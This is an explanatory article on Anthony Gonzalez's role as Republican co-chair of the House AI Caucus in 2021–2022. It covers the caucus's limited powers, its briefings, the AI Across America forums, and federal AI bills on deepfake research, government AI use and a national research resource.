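# Anthony Gonzalez as Republican co-chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus

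## What is the Congressional AI Caucus, and how did Gonzalez come to co-chair it?

Anthony Gonzalez, a Republican, represented Ohio's 16th congressional district in the US House of Representatives from January 3, 2019 to January 3, 2023. Before entering politics, he played wide receiver for the Indianapolis Colts and earned an MBA at Stanford. In the House, he sat on the Financial Services Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. During his second term, in the 117th Congress (2021 to 2022), he co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus (AI Caucus) with Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from California.

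The AI Caucus is a bipartisan group of House members who want to learn about AI and help their colleagues do the same. It is one of several hundred voluntary groups in the House, and is separate from the two parties' official organizations in Congress, which are sometimes also called caucuses.

### What a House caucus can and cannot do

That status is Congressional Member Organization (CMO), meaning a group that members have registered with the Committee on House Administration. *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (Eckman, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, sets out the rules. To register, members email the committee a letter on official letterhead with the group's name, its statement of purpose, the names of its officers and the contact details of the staff who will handle its business. At least one officer must be a member of the House. Registration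 lasts only for the current Congress, so a caucus must register again every two years to keep its status.

In return, the group gets very little. It may request internal House mail, a site on the House intranet and a postbox. Members may have their office staff help with caucus work, and may cover the caucus in their official communications and in a section of their official websites. But a CMO cannot have office space, a separate website, free postage or official money for stationery. Members cannot use their office allowances to support it as an independent entity, and neither they nor the caucus may accept private donations of money, goods or services for it. Members may spend their own money on it. The caucus has no employees and no legal identity.

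House groups once had more resources than this. The Democratic Study Group, which moderate and liberal Democrats set up in 1959, had an office in a House building and paid staff who wrote briefing papers on upcoming bills. By 1977, according to a survey that Eckman cites, 37 percent of House members relied heavily on its material for information about bills coming to the floor. In 1979 the House began to regulate groups that drew on members' allowances and office space, and in 1995 it replaced that category with the much more limited CMO. Since 2015 a few large caucuses have been able to pool staff money again, but a group needs shared employees from at least 30 members' offices to qualify, and only 11 groups had this status in the 117th Congress. The AI Caucus was much smaller. Its entry in the House's December 2020 list has two staff contacts, one aide in each co-chair's office.

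A caucus also has no formal power over legislation. Committees hold the hearings, amend the bills and send them to the floor, and a caucus co-chair gets no extra vote or power to preside there, though many members use caucuses to build support for bills. As co-chair, Gonzalez could call meetings, invite speakers, send letters under that title and put some of an aide's time into the subject. The post also made him the Republican whom people interested in AI policy would think to call.

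There is reason to discount the title of co-chair. Eckman counts 408 congressional member organizations in the 117th Congress, up from 105 two decades earlier, and reports the complaint that caucuses are now so numerous that they no longer mean much. Critics also worry that caucuses give special interests undue attention, and that a member who promotes a subject in a caucus and then handles bills on it in committee does not look impartial. The last worry applies to Gonzalez because he sat on the Science Committee, which deals with federal AI research.

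However, one benefit she lists is that a caucus can coordinate work on an issue where committee jurisdiction is unclear or fragmented, which applies to AI more than to most caucus subjects. Different House committees handle AI research, military AI and the use of AI in banking. A group that any member can join is a sensible place to brief members of all these committees at once, and the AI Caucus's founders intended it for briefings.

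### Founders, mission and motto

Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, and John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, formed the Congressional AI Caucus in the 115th Congress (2017 to 2018), according to *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, a GovernmentCIO Media & Research report on a technology forum for government officials. Under the mission statement it published during Olson's time, the caucus was to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of advances in AI, and to ensure that rapid innovation in the field "benefits Americans as fully as possible." It was to do this by bringing in experts from universities, government and business to talk about the latest technology.

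The second part of the mission statement is less neutral than the first. It takes rapid innovation as given and is about how to spread the gains, without addressing whether some of that innovation should slow down. Gonzalez inherited this mission and kept it. The statement reappears almost word for word in the press release he and McNerney issued in 2022 and on the caucus's current web page.

The founders also had a motto, "Educate then Legislate," which appears in the Congressional AI Caucus' *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, Olson's farewell to his co-chair after two years together. The motto suits a caucus, which can educate but must leave legislating to committees. Olson credited Delaney with bringing together experts, lawmakers and interested groups, and said that he himself would remain co-chair in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2020).

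McNerney took Delaney's place as co-chair. At the forum that GovernmentCIO Media & Research covered, he said that caucus meetings on the Hill usually draw few people, but that the AI Caucus averaged around 15 members of Congress, with staffers "packed shoulder to shoulder" even on days when most of Congress was flying home. This is his own estimate, and 15 members is only about 3 percent of the House. The staffers may be the more important audience, since they do much of the drafting.

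The same report attributed some of the turnout to fear that AI would eliminate a large share of American jobs. Olson said "we have to control that fear." He compared AI to earlier changes in technology that businesses had adapted to and dismissed talk of Armageddon, but said people needed to keep their own biases out of the programs. McNerney thought AI would replace parts of jobs and create new opportunities. Both men wanted federal agencies to share data and stop duplicating each other's AI projects. So when Gonzalez became co-chair, the caucus was already optimistic about AI and interested mainly in getting the government to understand and use it.

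Olson also told the forum that the caucus was beyond party politics and would "survive the elections coming up next November." He did not run in those elections, and his departure from Congress on January 3, 2021, opened the Republican co-chair position.

### When Gonzalez took over

Gonzalez worked on AI in both of his terms but did not co-chair the caucus in the first. The Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2020), the official register of caucuses, lists McNerney and Olson as the AI Caucus's only co-chairs in its revision of December 28, six days before the 116th Congress ended. Olson had promised two years earlier to stay on, and the register indicates that he did.

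The confusion may come from Gonzalez's role as co-chair of a different caucus. Future Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes him as co-chair of the Congressional Future Caucus when he wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about AI that December. A reader who comes across a 2019 letter on AI from "co-chair Rep. Anthony Gonzalez" could easily assume that he co-chaired the AI Caucus.

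Pinning down the start of his tenure is harder. The obvious place to look is the register for the new Congress, the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2021), which exists in revisions of March 22, April 27, May 19 and August 18. None of the four has an AI caucus under any name. The alphabetical run goes from the Arthritis Caucus straight to the ASEAN Caucus, where a year earlier the Artificial Intelligence Caucus had stood between them. So the whole group is missing, and not merely the name of a Republican co-chair. Anthony Gonzalez does not appear as an officer of any other caucus either. (There is a "Rep. Tony Gonzalez" under the Hispanic Conference, but that is a misspelling of Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican.)

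A later copy of the register, archived in September 2022, lists no AI caucus under A or C. This is weak evidence about 2022 because the copy was out of date. It still lists Don Young of Alaska, who had died that March, as co-chair of several groups. It also omits the Cambodia Caucus and the Cancer Caucus, both of which were in the August 2021 revision.

There are two plausible explanations for the gap. The simpler one is that McNerney and Gonzalez registered the caucus late. The August 2021 revision has roughly 350 entries, while Eckman counts 408 for the whole 117th Congress, so dozens of groups seem to have registered after that date, and the AI Caucus could easily have been one of them. The other explanation is that the caucus ran unregistered for some or all of the period. This is allowed, and the main drawback is losing conveniences such as the intranet site. Eckman counts 337 unregistered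 House groups in the same Congress, some of which work much like CMOs. Late registration seems somewhat likelier, because the caucus had registered before and the paperwork is trivial, but the surviving lists don't show which explanation is right.

The evidence that Gonzalez held the post is a March 2022 press release in which the Congressional AI Caucus announced two new vice chairs and a project on local access to AI education and research. It refers in passing to McNerney and Gonzalez as "the Co-Chairs", as people already in the job, so Gonzalez must have taken over some time before, though how long before is unclear. He cannot have succeeded Olson earlier than January 3, 2021, and he left Congress exactly two years after that, so he was co-chair for at most two years. Only the last nine or ten months of his tenure are firmly documented.

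### Why Gonzalez?

There seems to be no public statement on why Gonzalez got the post. The March 2022 release does not give a reason, and there is no known announcement of his selection from McNerney, Olson or Gonzalez. The registration rules that Eckman describes require a caucus to name its officers but do not prescribe how to choose them, so a new co-chair can take over without a vote or formal nomination that would leave a record. By custom the two co-chairs come from different parties, so with Olson gone, McNerney needed a Republican.

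Gonzalez's earlier record makes him an unsurprising choice. In his first term he had introduced a bill for federal research on detecting deepfakes, and he and Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, had written the letter asking NIST to develop a voluntary framework for the use of AI. He also sat on the Science Committee and had some experience running a bipartisan caucus. This record probably helped him, but that is an inference, and a personal connection or a willingness to do the work could explain the choice just as well.

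## What did the caucus do under McNerney and Gonzalez?

Under McNerney and Gonzalez, the AI Caucus held briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and in 2022 it helped run a series of forums on AI around the country. There are few public records of the briefings from these two years. The briefings of 2019 and 2020, when Olson was still the Republican co-chair, are better documented, and the format seems to have changed little afterwards.

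### Briefings before Gonzalez

The caucus was due to hold a panel with CompTIA, a trade association for the computing industry, in a House office building on June 21, 2019. McNerney and Olson were to give opening remarks, and then three experts would discuss the uses of AI: a director of business development at Intel, a senior fellow at Dell EMC and a professor of computational biology from the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. CompTIA handled registration and advertised a discussion of the "benefits and challenges" of AI, but its announcement had much more on the benefits (CompTIA, 2019). Two of the three speakers came from companies that sell hardware for running AI.

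The audience for such events was small but keen. The caucus had 24 members in September 2019, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, so McNerney's estimate of about 15 members at an average meeting would be a high turnout. (Some of the 15 may have been visitors from outside the caucus.)

By October 2020 the caucus had held at least four meetings with industry on subjects such as bias and the security of personal information, according to FedScoop's *AI Caucus could help generate support for much-needed legislation*. It was also working with House committees and NIST on a common vocabulary for AI. That work was probably more useful than the meetings, since members can't write a rule against biased algorithms until they agree on what counts as bias.

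Co-chairs McNerney and Olson disagreed on what should follow the caucus's educational work. MeriTalk reported that McNerney wanted federal standards on data security and bias, while Olson asked for a "soft, soft touch with regulation." Briefings suited them because they could host one together without resolving that disagreement.

Olson was also looking for a Republican to replace him. At the conference FedScoop covered, held on October 23, 2020, according to MeriTalk, he said he had found several candidates and that some of them "will surprise you." He didn't name them, so it is unclear whether Gonzalez was one of them.

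### Briefings in 2021 and 2022

Caucus attendance had fallen by the time Gonzalez took over. In Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* (2023), McNerney recalled that it dropped "pretty significantly" after the COVID-19 pandemic and the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, though he gave no figures. The attack came three days after the new Congress began, so the decline covers nearly all of Gonzalez's tenure, and the estimate of 15 members is probably too high for his years.

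The Alliance for Innovative Regulation's *Congressional AI Caucus Briefing* describes a virtual session that the caucus organized for congressional staff on developments in the AI market and how Congress could promote safe AI. The head of the Alliance, a nonprofit, moderated part of it. McNerney spoke as co-chair at a virtual briefing by the Task Force on American Innovation, a coalition of companies, universities and scientific societies that supports federal research funding. The panelists came from Google, IBM, a university and a national laboratory. According to ASME's *Task Force on American Innovation Webinar on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, McNerney described the caucus's goals and some of the questions then before Congress, including federal agencies' use of AI, consumer safety and bias. Neither account is dated, so either briefing could fall outside Gonzalez's tenure.

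There is little record of Gonzalez's own part in this work. ProPublica lists 39 of his press statements from January 2021 to May 2022, on subjects ranging from veterans' health care to a falling Chinese rocket. Only one, from March 18, 2022, is about the caucus. The list may be incomplete, but no letter or statement from 2021 in the caucus's name seems to survive either.

### The March 2022 announcement

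That statement is the fullest record of what McNerney and Gonzalez wanted to do with the caucus. They announced that Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, would join them as vice chairs, and that the four would start AI Across America, a project to support public and private efforts to bring AI education, training and research to communities across the country. The caucus would work with SeedAI, a nonprofit, to gather experts from different disciplines, regions and social backgrounds in a series of forums. After an "initial exploratory period," the four would announce lines of work and potential outputs for that Congress, which had nine and a half months left.

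The co-chairs presented this as a matter of international competition. They argued in the Congressional AI Caucus release that to compete on the world stage, "we have to be competitive across the United ..." The caucus could help because its members could bring in people from districts across the country, find out which local programs worked and spread them elsewhere. The vice chairs added that investment in research and education would make AI safer and more ethical.

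McCaul and SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, later made the argument more fully in an InnovationMap guest column, *Now is the time to plan for the future of Houston's tech*. They wrote that China has a far larger population and can spend money faster and on a larger scale, and that the United States should respond by drawing on the talents of more Americans. They also warned that AI made from the perspective of a small group could disproportionately harm everyone else.

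AI talent clusters in a few places partly because people in the field benefit from working near each other. Spreading the resources more widely might therefore make access fairer without making the country as a whole more competitive. Neither the co-chairs nor McCaul addressed this gap in the argument. Still, the argument was good coalition politics, because Republicans worried about China and Democrats worried about unequal access could support the same project.

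SeedAI, a nonprofit, was about five months old at the time. Carson launched it in October 2021, according to TheBridge's *Austin Carson*. He had previously set up the Washington government affairs office of the chipmaker NVIDIA and, as Stanford HAI's *Austin Carson* also notes, had been McCaul's legislative director. The caucus announced its partnership with SeedAI in the same release that named McCaul a vice chair. Carson's connection to McCaul may explain how such a new group got the role.

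Carson took his model from the University of Florida. In *No, Your Computer Isn't Listening to You*, an episode of the podcast Tech'ed Up, he recalled that an NVIDIA co-founder who had studied there gave something like $70 million to $100 million, perhaps jointly with the company. He said the state and the university also invested heavily. The university got a powerful computer to use with its large stock of health data, hired researchers and teachers, and shared its AI curriculum with nearby institutions that had fewer resources. Carson wanted to adapt this model to other communities. He left NVIDIA to do it because he thought a project with so many public and private partners would be hard to run from inside a company.

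### Where the forums took place

Carson's *Written Comments* to a Senate forum in 2023 lists four AI Across America forums in the project's first year, in Palo Alto, Chicago, Houston and Washington.

The first was at Stanford University on June 2, 2022. *AI Across America* (2022), an advance notice from TheBridge, a networking organization for people in technology and politics, listed Eshoo and participants from 16 organizations, 14 of them companies, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Palantir. Participants were to split into off-the-record groups to discuss equity in AI, how startups and communities could support each other, what communities need in order to build AI, how to test it, and its use in the public sector.

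The second was on the South Side of Chicago on August 4. TheBridge (2022) announced a more varied group of speakers: Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat; Erwin Gianchandani, who led the National Science Foundation's new technology directorate; Tyrance Billingsley II, the founder of Black Tech Street; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman on OpenAI's board. The groups there were to discuss who faces barriers to working in AI, how to avoid the mistakes made with earlier technologies, and how communities could use new kinds of public investment.

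In an October 2022 talk, Quorum's *Building AI Across America*, Carson confirmed that both events took place and described them as a deliberate contrast. The Stanford event focused on what the technology industry had tried to do about its known problems and where it had failed. The Chicago event focused on what was already working for people on the South Side and which assumptions of well-meaning outsiders were wrong. Carson also hoped to connect people as the project moved around the country. For example, he said that Shell and students at a community college were both working on predicting when equipment would need maintenance, and that someone should put them together.

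The Houston forum came later in 2022. McCaul and Carson's column is undated, but they wrote it the week of the forum, after the CHIPS and Science Act passed that summer and before McCaul's ninth term ended on January 3, 2023. They chose Houston because it was near McCaul's district and its technology workforce was growing while established hubs were losing people. The Washington forum is less well documented and could have taken place after McNerney and Gonzalez left Congress.

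Neither co-chair is named as a speaker at the Stanford or Chicago forums, and the Republican who promoted the Houston event was McCaul rather than Gonzalez. The vice chairs seem to have represented the project publicly. Palo Alto was in Eshoo's district, and Houston bordered McCaul's. None of the four forums was in Ohio. Cleveland, near Gonzalez's old district, got an event only under the successor program, Hack the Future.

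The outputs the caucus had promised for that Congress are missing from the public record. There seems to be no report from the forums, and Carson mentioned none to the Senate. He did draw three recommendations from SeedAI's work as a whole: bringing AI tools and training directly to communities, building shared national infrastructure for AI research, and creating affordable platforms for learning about AI. He said SeedAI had explored the second in partnership with the caucus and a federal task force. But it is impossible to tell how much the forums contributed to these recommendations, especially since the Stanford discussions were off the record.

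SeedAI continued its work with a March 2023 event in Austin that included a panel called "Building AI Across America," where McCaul also spoke (TheBridge, *AI For The People at SXSW 2023*, 2023). By September 2024 it had run nine Hack the Future events and given more than $90,000 in small grants across nine colleges and universities (Wilson, *Testimony of Denzel Wilson*, 2024). The largest event was at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, where 2,244 people looked for flaws in AI models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. The caucus began helping to plan it in early 2023, after Gonzalez had left. SeedAI has since run a workshop with National Science Foundation funding on much the same theme of access to AI for all Americans, published as SeedAI's *AI-Ready America*.

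### What briefings can change

Carson's talk is a good guide to what briefings are for, because he had both given and attended them. He divided congressional staff into enthusiasts, people who are interested but busy, and people who will listen only if they see a benefit for their boss, their district or their own career. Even the enthusiasts often know only what they have picked up from a few meetings and from preparing for hearings. Many are embarrassed to admit this, as he had been when he was "the AI guy." A briefing can teach them enough to ask sensible questions. He also thought that small provisions, such as which agencies take part in a program or how they test a system, matter unusually much in a young field. Staff can influence these without a big political fight.

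The best evidence that educating staff leads to laws comes from the Senate, which has its own AI caucus. Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich founded it in 2019, and two graduates of the Wilson Center's technology seminars staffed it. In the Wilson Center's *A Critical Non-Partisan Policy Concern*, an adviser to Portman said that by December 2020 all of the caucus's initiatives were on course to become law by the end of that Congress. However, Portman and Heinrich were pushing AI legislation themselves, so it is hard to know how much the seminars contributed. A series of seminars for two aides who then work on AI bills is also much more intensive than a panel anyone can drop in on.

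Dragos Tudorache, who helped steer the European Union's AI Act through the European Parliament, contacted McNerney in 2021 to hear what American policymakers thought about AI. In 2023, he told Roll Call that his briefings had steadily enlarged the group of European lawmakers who understood the subject, while in the US "it remained that handful of lawmakers" until ChatGPT came out. This fits McNerney's memory of falling attendance. But the comparison is a bit unfair to the caucus, because members of the European Parliament had to vote on a major AI bill, while House members had no such deadline.

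McNerney did not think briefings were enough either. He told the 2020 conference that Congress needed its own group of technical experts. Congress used to get this kind of advice from its Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995.

### Reliance on companies and nonprofits

The caucus had no such office to rely on and no staff or budget of its own, so it had to get its expertise from outside. Much of that expertise was in companies with a stake in the outcome. Soon after Gonzalez left, the caucus held an introduction to AI with IBM and Carson, according to Axios' *Who's schooling Congress on AI* (2023). In the same article, an IBM vice president argued that consumer products such as ChatGPT carry fundamentally different risks from IBM's AI work. He may well have been right, but a company that teaches lawmakers what AI is can also influence which kinds of AI they worry about.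 A veteran lobbyist told Axios that smaller companies find it harder to be heard than large ones like IBM, Google and Microsoft.

An older criticism was that caucus members took campaign donations from companies with AI interests. The Washington Times (2018) reported, for example, that Derek Kilmer received $19,200 from Microsoft and $10,500 from Boeing. The article appeared before either McNerney or Gonzalez was co-chair. The donations are also weak evidence of influence over AI policy, because Kilmer represented Washington state, where both companies are among the largest employers and would have had many other reasons to donate.

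Carson defended outside partners by arguing that they can be useful without lobbying in the usual sense. He advised them to invest in bodies such as the AI Caucus and to answer questions that staff are already asking, instead of handing over marketing material. He thought SeedAI was freer to do this than a company because it had no shareholders, though he was happy for companies to make money from plans that also helped people. His position is reasonable, but it relies on partners to judge what counts as help, and SeedAI was itself campaigning for federal spending on AI research infrastructure.

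The caucus could have reduced the problem by always inviting speakers whose interests differed from those of the companies on the panel. The Chicago line-up, which included a federal science official and a community organizer, came closer to this than the CompTIA panel had. None of the known line-ups from McNerney's years as co-chair, with Olson or with Gonzalez, includes a prominent critic of the AI industry.

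## What AI policy did Gonzalez and McNerney pursue, and what became law?

Gonzalez and McNerney wanted more federal research on AI, voluntary standards for its developers, and clearer rules for the government's own use of it. Their main AI bills would not have limited what private companies, including those that sent speakers to caucus briefings, could build or sell to the public. Three measures that one or both men had worked on became law between December 23, 2020 and January 1, 2021, just before Gonzalez could have become co-chair. A bill he cosponsored in 2022 failed, but Congress enacted very similar text that December.

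### What Gonzalez said about AI

The December 2019 request to NIST for a voluntary framework is the best guide to Gonzalez's general view of AI. Besides Soto, his partners in the request included Suzan DelBene, a Washington Democrat, and Pete Olson, according to BSA (2019), a trade association for business software companies. So Gonzalez had worked with Olson on AI at least a year before succeeding him as co-chair, which makes it more plausible that a personal connection helped him get the post.

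His argument was about international competition. In a statement that Future Caucus published, he called AI a potentially defining technology for future generations and warned that "a failure to lead now could leave the door open for other countries" to have more say in how people use it. Foreign governments were investing more in AI at the time, partly because they saw an advantage in being first to set a clear framework.

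This argument depends on other countries following an American framework. The US Chamber of Commerce, which asked NIST for a similar framework in 2020, thought it would send a powerful signal to trading partners. That is plausible for countries with no AI rules of their own. But a government can pass binding rules for any American company that sells there, whatever NIST recommends, as the European Union later did with its AI Act. Gonzalez did not address this problem in his statement.

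Gonzalez was more interested in competition with China than in AI itself. In ProPublica's list of his press statements, six titles from 2021 mention China or its government, and only one mentions AI.

When Gonzalez talked about particular dangers of AI, he usually meant people misusing it. He wanted to detect deepfakes (realistic fake video, audio or images) to stop "scammers and foreign entities" from harming Americans. On privacy, he wanted the government to collect information securely when it used AI. He said much less about bias. When he and Brenda Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill on government AI data, Lawrence talked about finding and removing "discriminatory biases." Gonzalez's comment, in the release that Vote Smart reproduces, was only about privacy and security.

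None of these statements mentions AI causing a catastrophe or people losing control of AI systems. They are short and promote particular measures, so they are weak evidence of what he thought in private.

Gonzalez also had a more formal platform on AI than the caucus. In the 117th Congress he was the ranking member, or senior Republican, on the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Resolution* (2021), which committee chair Maxine Waters offered that October to reauthorize the group, lists him in that role and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as the task force's chair. The task force could report its findings to the committee, and it held ten hearings over the 116th and 117th Congresses, according to a staff memo from the House Financial Services Committee (2024). It covered only AI within the committee's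 jurisdiction, so it was an unlikely place to discuss loss of control. Gonzalez may have raised the subject there anyway, but he didn't mention it in the letter and releases in which he set out his AI policy.

### The letter and NIST's framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, the month Gonzalez left Congress. It resembles what he and his partners had asked for in their 2019 letter, a voluntary framework that would increase trust in AI. They had also asked NIST to use its experience of working with both government and industry. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), an early request for public comment, NIST said the framework would be voluntary and should help people build trustworthiness into the design, development, use and evaluation of AI.

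Gonzalez and Soto wanted a framework to guide the expansion of AI across the country, including ethical practice, whereas NIST's framework focuses on managing risks to individuals, organizations and society. The software industry's reply to the letter was closer to what NIST produced. BSA's policy director called for a risk management approach like the existing ones for privacy and security, covering an AI system's whole life cycle.

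There is no evidence that the letter led to the framework. The direct cause was the National AI Initiative Act, which ordered NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework for AI. Business groups had also asked for one, and NIST had already published reports on AI before Gonzalez and Soto wrote, so it is hard to give a letter from four House members much of the credit.

The framework could still serve Gonzalez's original purpose. In October 2023, House Science Committee Democrats (2023) praised it as a "best-in-class, voluntary framework" and asked NIST to have it translated into several languages. Foreign companies and governments are more likely to adopt American guidance if it is available in their own languages.

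### Laws passed before Gonzalez was co-chair

McNerney's main AI bill, the AI in Government Act (H.R. 2575), was meant to make the government competent to use AI. He introduced it on May 8, 2019, with Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican. As MeriTalk described it that summer, the bill would give the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, a center of expertise to advise agencies on AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, would issue a memorandum on governing AI, and each agency would respond with its own plan. The government's personnel office would identify the skills AI jobs require and create or revise a job category for them. The personnel provision may be the most useful, because an agency with no one who understands AI is unlikely to write a good plan for it.

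McNerney told a Politico event in July 2019 that there was a "tremendous need for government leadership in artificial intelligence," including more federal money for university research. He expected the House Oversight Committee to hold hearings on his AI in Government Act that September. The House took up the bill a year later, on September 14, 2020, under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (the debate is in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020)). After the House passed it, Congress included the measure in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, a large spending package. It became law on December 27, 2020, according to AGORA's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. McNerney shares the credit with Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, who later claimed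 a provision in the same package on effective, ethical and accountable federal use of AI that seems to be this one.

Gonzalez's clearest success on AI was his own bill, the IOGAN Act. He introduced it as H.R. 4355 in September 2019 with Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, and two Democrats, Haley Stevens of Michigan and Katie Hill of California. It eventually had ten sponsors, including Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the Science Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2019). Earlier that year, Gonzalez and Norma Torres, a California Democrat, had won unanimous House support for an NDAA amendment directing the Defense Department to identify and address manipulated media, according to Vote Smart's *Bipartisan Group Introduces New Bill to Combat "Deepfake" Technology, Promote National Security*.

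The bill is named after generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing convincing fakes in which two neural networks compete. The generator produces artificial images or other content, and the discriminator is trained to detect it. Each improves in response to the other, so the fakes become harder to spot.

The final law, the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), requires the National Science Foundation (NSF) to support research on manipulated and synthetic content. This may include tools for checking whether a recording is authentic, watermarks for AI-generated media, and studies of how people react to fakes and how they can learn to recognize them. NIST must support research to develop measurements and standards for tools that examine such content. It must also consult companies, universities and the public, and consider whether a continuing partnership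 with industry could develop voluntary standards. Congress gave the heads of the two agencies a year to report on whether they could work with companies, including digital media companies, to detect fakes.

These duties are fairly light. The research topics are optional, and although Future Caucus described the bill as providing increased funding, the law does not authorize a specific sum. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $6 million from 2020 to 2025, MeriTalk reported. The law does not require anyone to label or remove deepfakes, and it creates no penalty for using them to deceive people. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, thought this was a strength because the same technology has legitimate uses in video editing. That is a good argument against banning the technology, but a much weaker one against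 punishing people who use it for fraud. The law would hinder the scammers and foreign entities Gonzalez mentioned only if the research led to better detectors.

Congress noted in the law that generative adversarial networks, the technology in its title, were unlikely to remain the only way to make credible deepfakes, and sensibly extended the agencies' duties to other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content. The popular image generators of 2022 used a different technique, diffusion, so a law limited to generative adversarial networks would have been out of date within two years.

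Gonzalez's version passed the House on December 9, 2019, and then stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee. A companion bill, S. 2904, from Senators Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, became law instead. The Senate passed it on November 18, 2020, and the House on December 8. Gonzalez's office announced the next day that his bill was headed to the President's desk, although the bill Congress had passed was the Senate companion. President Trump signed S. 2904 on December 23.

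The third measure, the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act (H.R. 7096), was a plan for shared AI research infrastructure. Anna Eshoo, later a vice chair of the caucus, introduced it on June 4, 2020, with Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, as original cosponsors. It aimed to give researchers and students access to computing power, usable data sets and technical support through what news coverage called a national research cloud. According to Eggerton's *Legislation Would Create AI Research Cloud*, Portman, who introduced the Senate version with Martin Heinrich, argued that anyone in the country with talent in computer science should be able to pursue good ideas. He also presented the cloud as a way to stay ahead of China.

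The US Congress' *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) would have created a group of 12 experts, four each from the federal government, universities and private organizations, to decide whether to build a research cloud and how. They would have had to work out who should own and run the system, how to pay for it, how to keep it secure and how to protect privacy and civil liberties. An interim report would have been due within six months of the last appointment and a final one three months later. Giving a third of the seats to private organizations would have brought in useful expertise, but some of those members could have come from companies hoping to sell the large amount of computing power a research cloud needs.

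H.R. 7096 never left the Science Committee, but section 5106 of the National AI Initiative Act authorized the task force, as the US Congress (2025) noted in a later bill. Congress passed the Initiative Act, a broader law to coordinate federal AI research, as one division of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. The US Code (2020) dates the act to January 1, 2021. Section 5106 is the clearest link between the act and the two co-chairs, since McNerney had also cosponsored H.R. 7096.

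The task force later recommended building the resource. The NSF started a pilot in early 2024, and the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the full version, was still before Congress in June 2026.

### Did the caucus back any bills?

The AI Caucus is not known to have endorsed any bill as a group, either under Olson and McNerney or under Gonzalez and McNerney. The March 2022 press release is about a project, and the co-chairs supported bills in their own names rather than the caucus's.

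Eshoo's task force bill comes closest to being a caucus bill. LegiScan's *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (2020) lists nine House sponsors, including McNerney, Gonzalez and Eshoo. The Senate sponsors were the two founders of the Senate's AI caucus. Members who knew each other from AI work were clearly cooperating, but Gonzalez was the only Republican House sponsor, even though the caucus had plenty of other Republicans.

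### Gonzalez's bills in 2021 and 2022

On September 3, 2021, Gonzalez and four other House members introduced a bill for a joint US-Israel AI research center. The others were Republican Mike Waltz of Florida and Democrats Grace Meng of New York, Dean Phillips of Minnesota and Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts, who also served on the Financial Services task force. Under the bill, the Secretary of State would consult the Secretary of Commerce and other agency heads and set up the center in the United States as a hub for research by governments, companies and universities in both countries. Marco Rubio, Maria Cantwell and two other senators had a companion bill.

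In the Office of Congressman Jake Auchincloss' *Auchincloss Introduces Bill to Create a U.S.-Israel Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2021), the bill's sponsors said more about the alliance with Israel than about the research. Gonzalez called Israel the most important American ally in the Middle East and wanted the two countries' security partnership to extend to emerging technology. Auchincloss said the United States had to prepare to compete with the Chinese Communist Party. Neither explained why this cooperation needed a new center or what the center would study first. The announcement does not include a bill number, and the bill does not appear to have become law.

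Gonzalez's other AI bill, the Government Ownership and Oversight of Data in Artificial Intelligence (GOOD AI) Act, H.R. 7296, dates from March 30, 2022. It is the only one that certainly falls within his time as co-chair. Lawrence sponsored it, and Gonzalez was the only cosponsor. It was the House companion to a bill by Senators Peters and Portman. Lawrence and Peters were both from Michigan, and Gonzalez and Portman were from Ohio, so the senators may have recruited colleagues from their own states.

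They were concerned about contractors misusing data. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Peters Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Privacy* cites reports that AI companies working for federal law enforcement had misused information they collected, and that agencies had failed to make contractors protect such data. The main example was facial recognition, since a contractor that scans faces for the government could end up with a database it could sell or leak.

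The bill tried to solve the problem by changing the contracts. The US Congress' *GOOD AI Act of 2022* (2022) would give the director of OMB 45 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Hygiene Working Group, with members from existing councils of federal officials. Within a year, the director would consult the group and create a way to ensure that federal AI contracts addressed privacy, civil rights and the ownership and security of data. Contracts would also have to require protection for training data and algorithms against misuse and tampering. The rules would cover specialized AI systems but not common products that contain some AI, such as word processors.

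The senators said their bill would make clear that the government ultimately owned the information. The House text is weaker because it would only require contracts to "address" ownership, which leaves OMB to decide who owns what. It also doesn't mention discriminatory bias, although Lawrence promised in her release that the working group would develop practices for reducing it. On bias, Gonzalez's bill relied on his co-chair's law, requiring contracts to follow the OMB memorandum that McNerney's AI in Government Act had created.

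H.R. 7296 went to the House Oversight Committee and did not advance further. A Senate committee approved the Senate bill in November 2021 and sent it to the full Senate in February 2022, but Open States' *GOOD AI Act of 2021* (2021) lists no vote after that.

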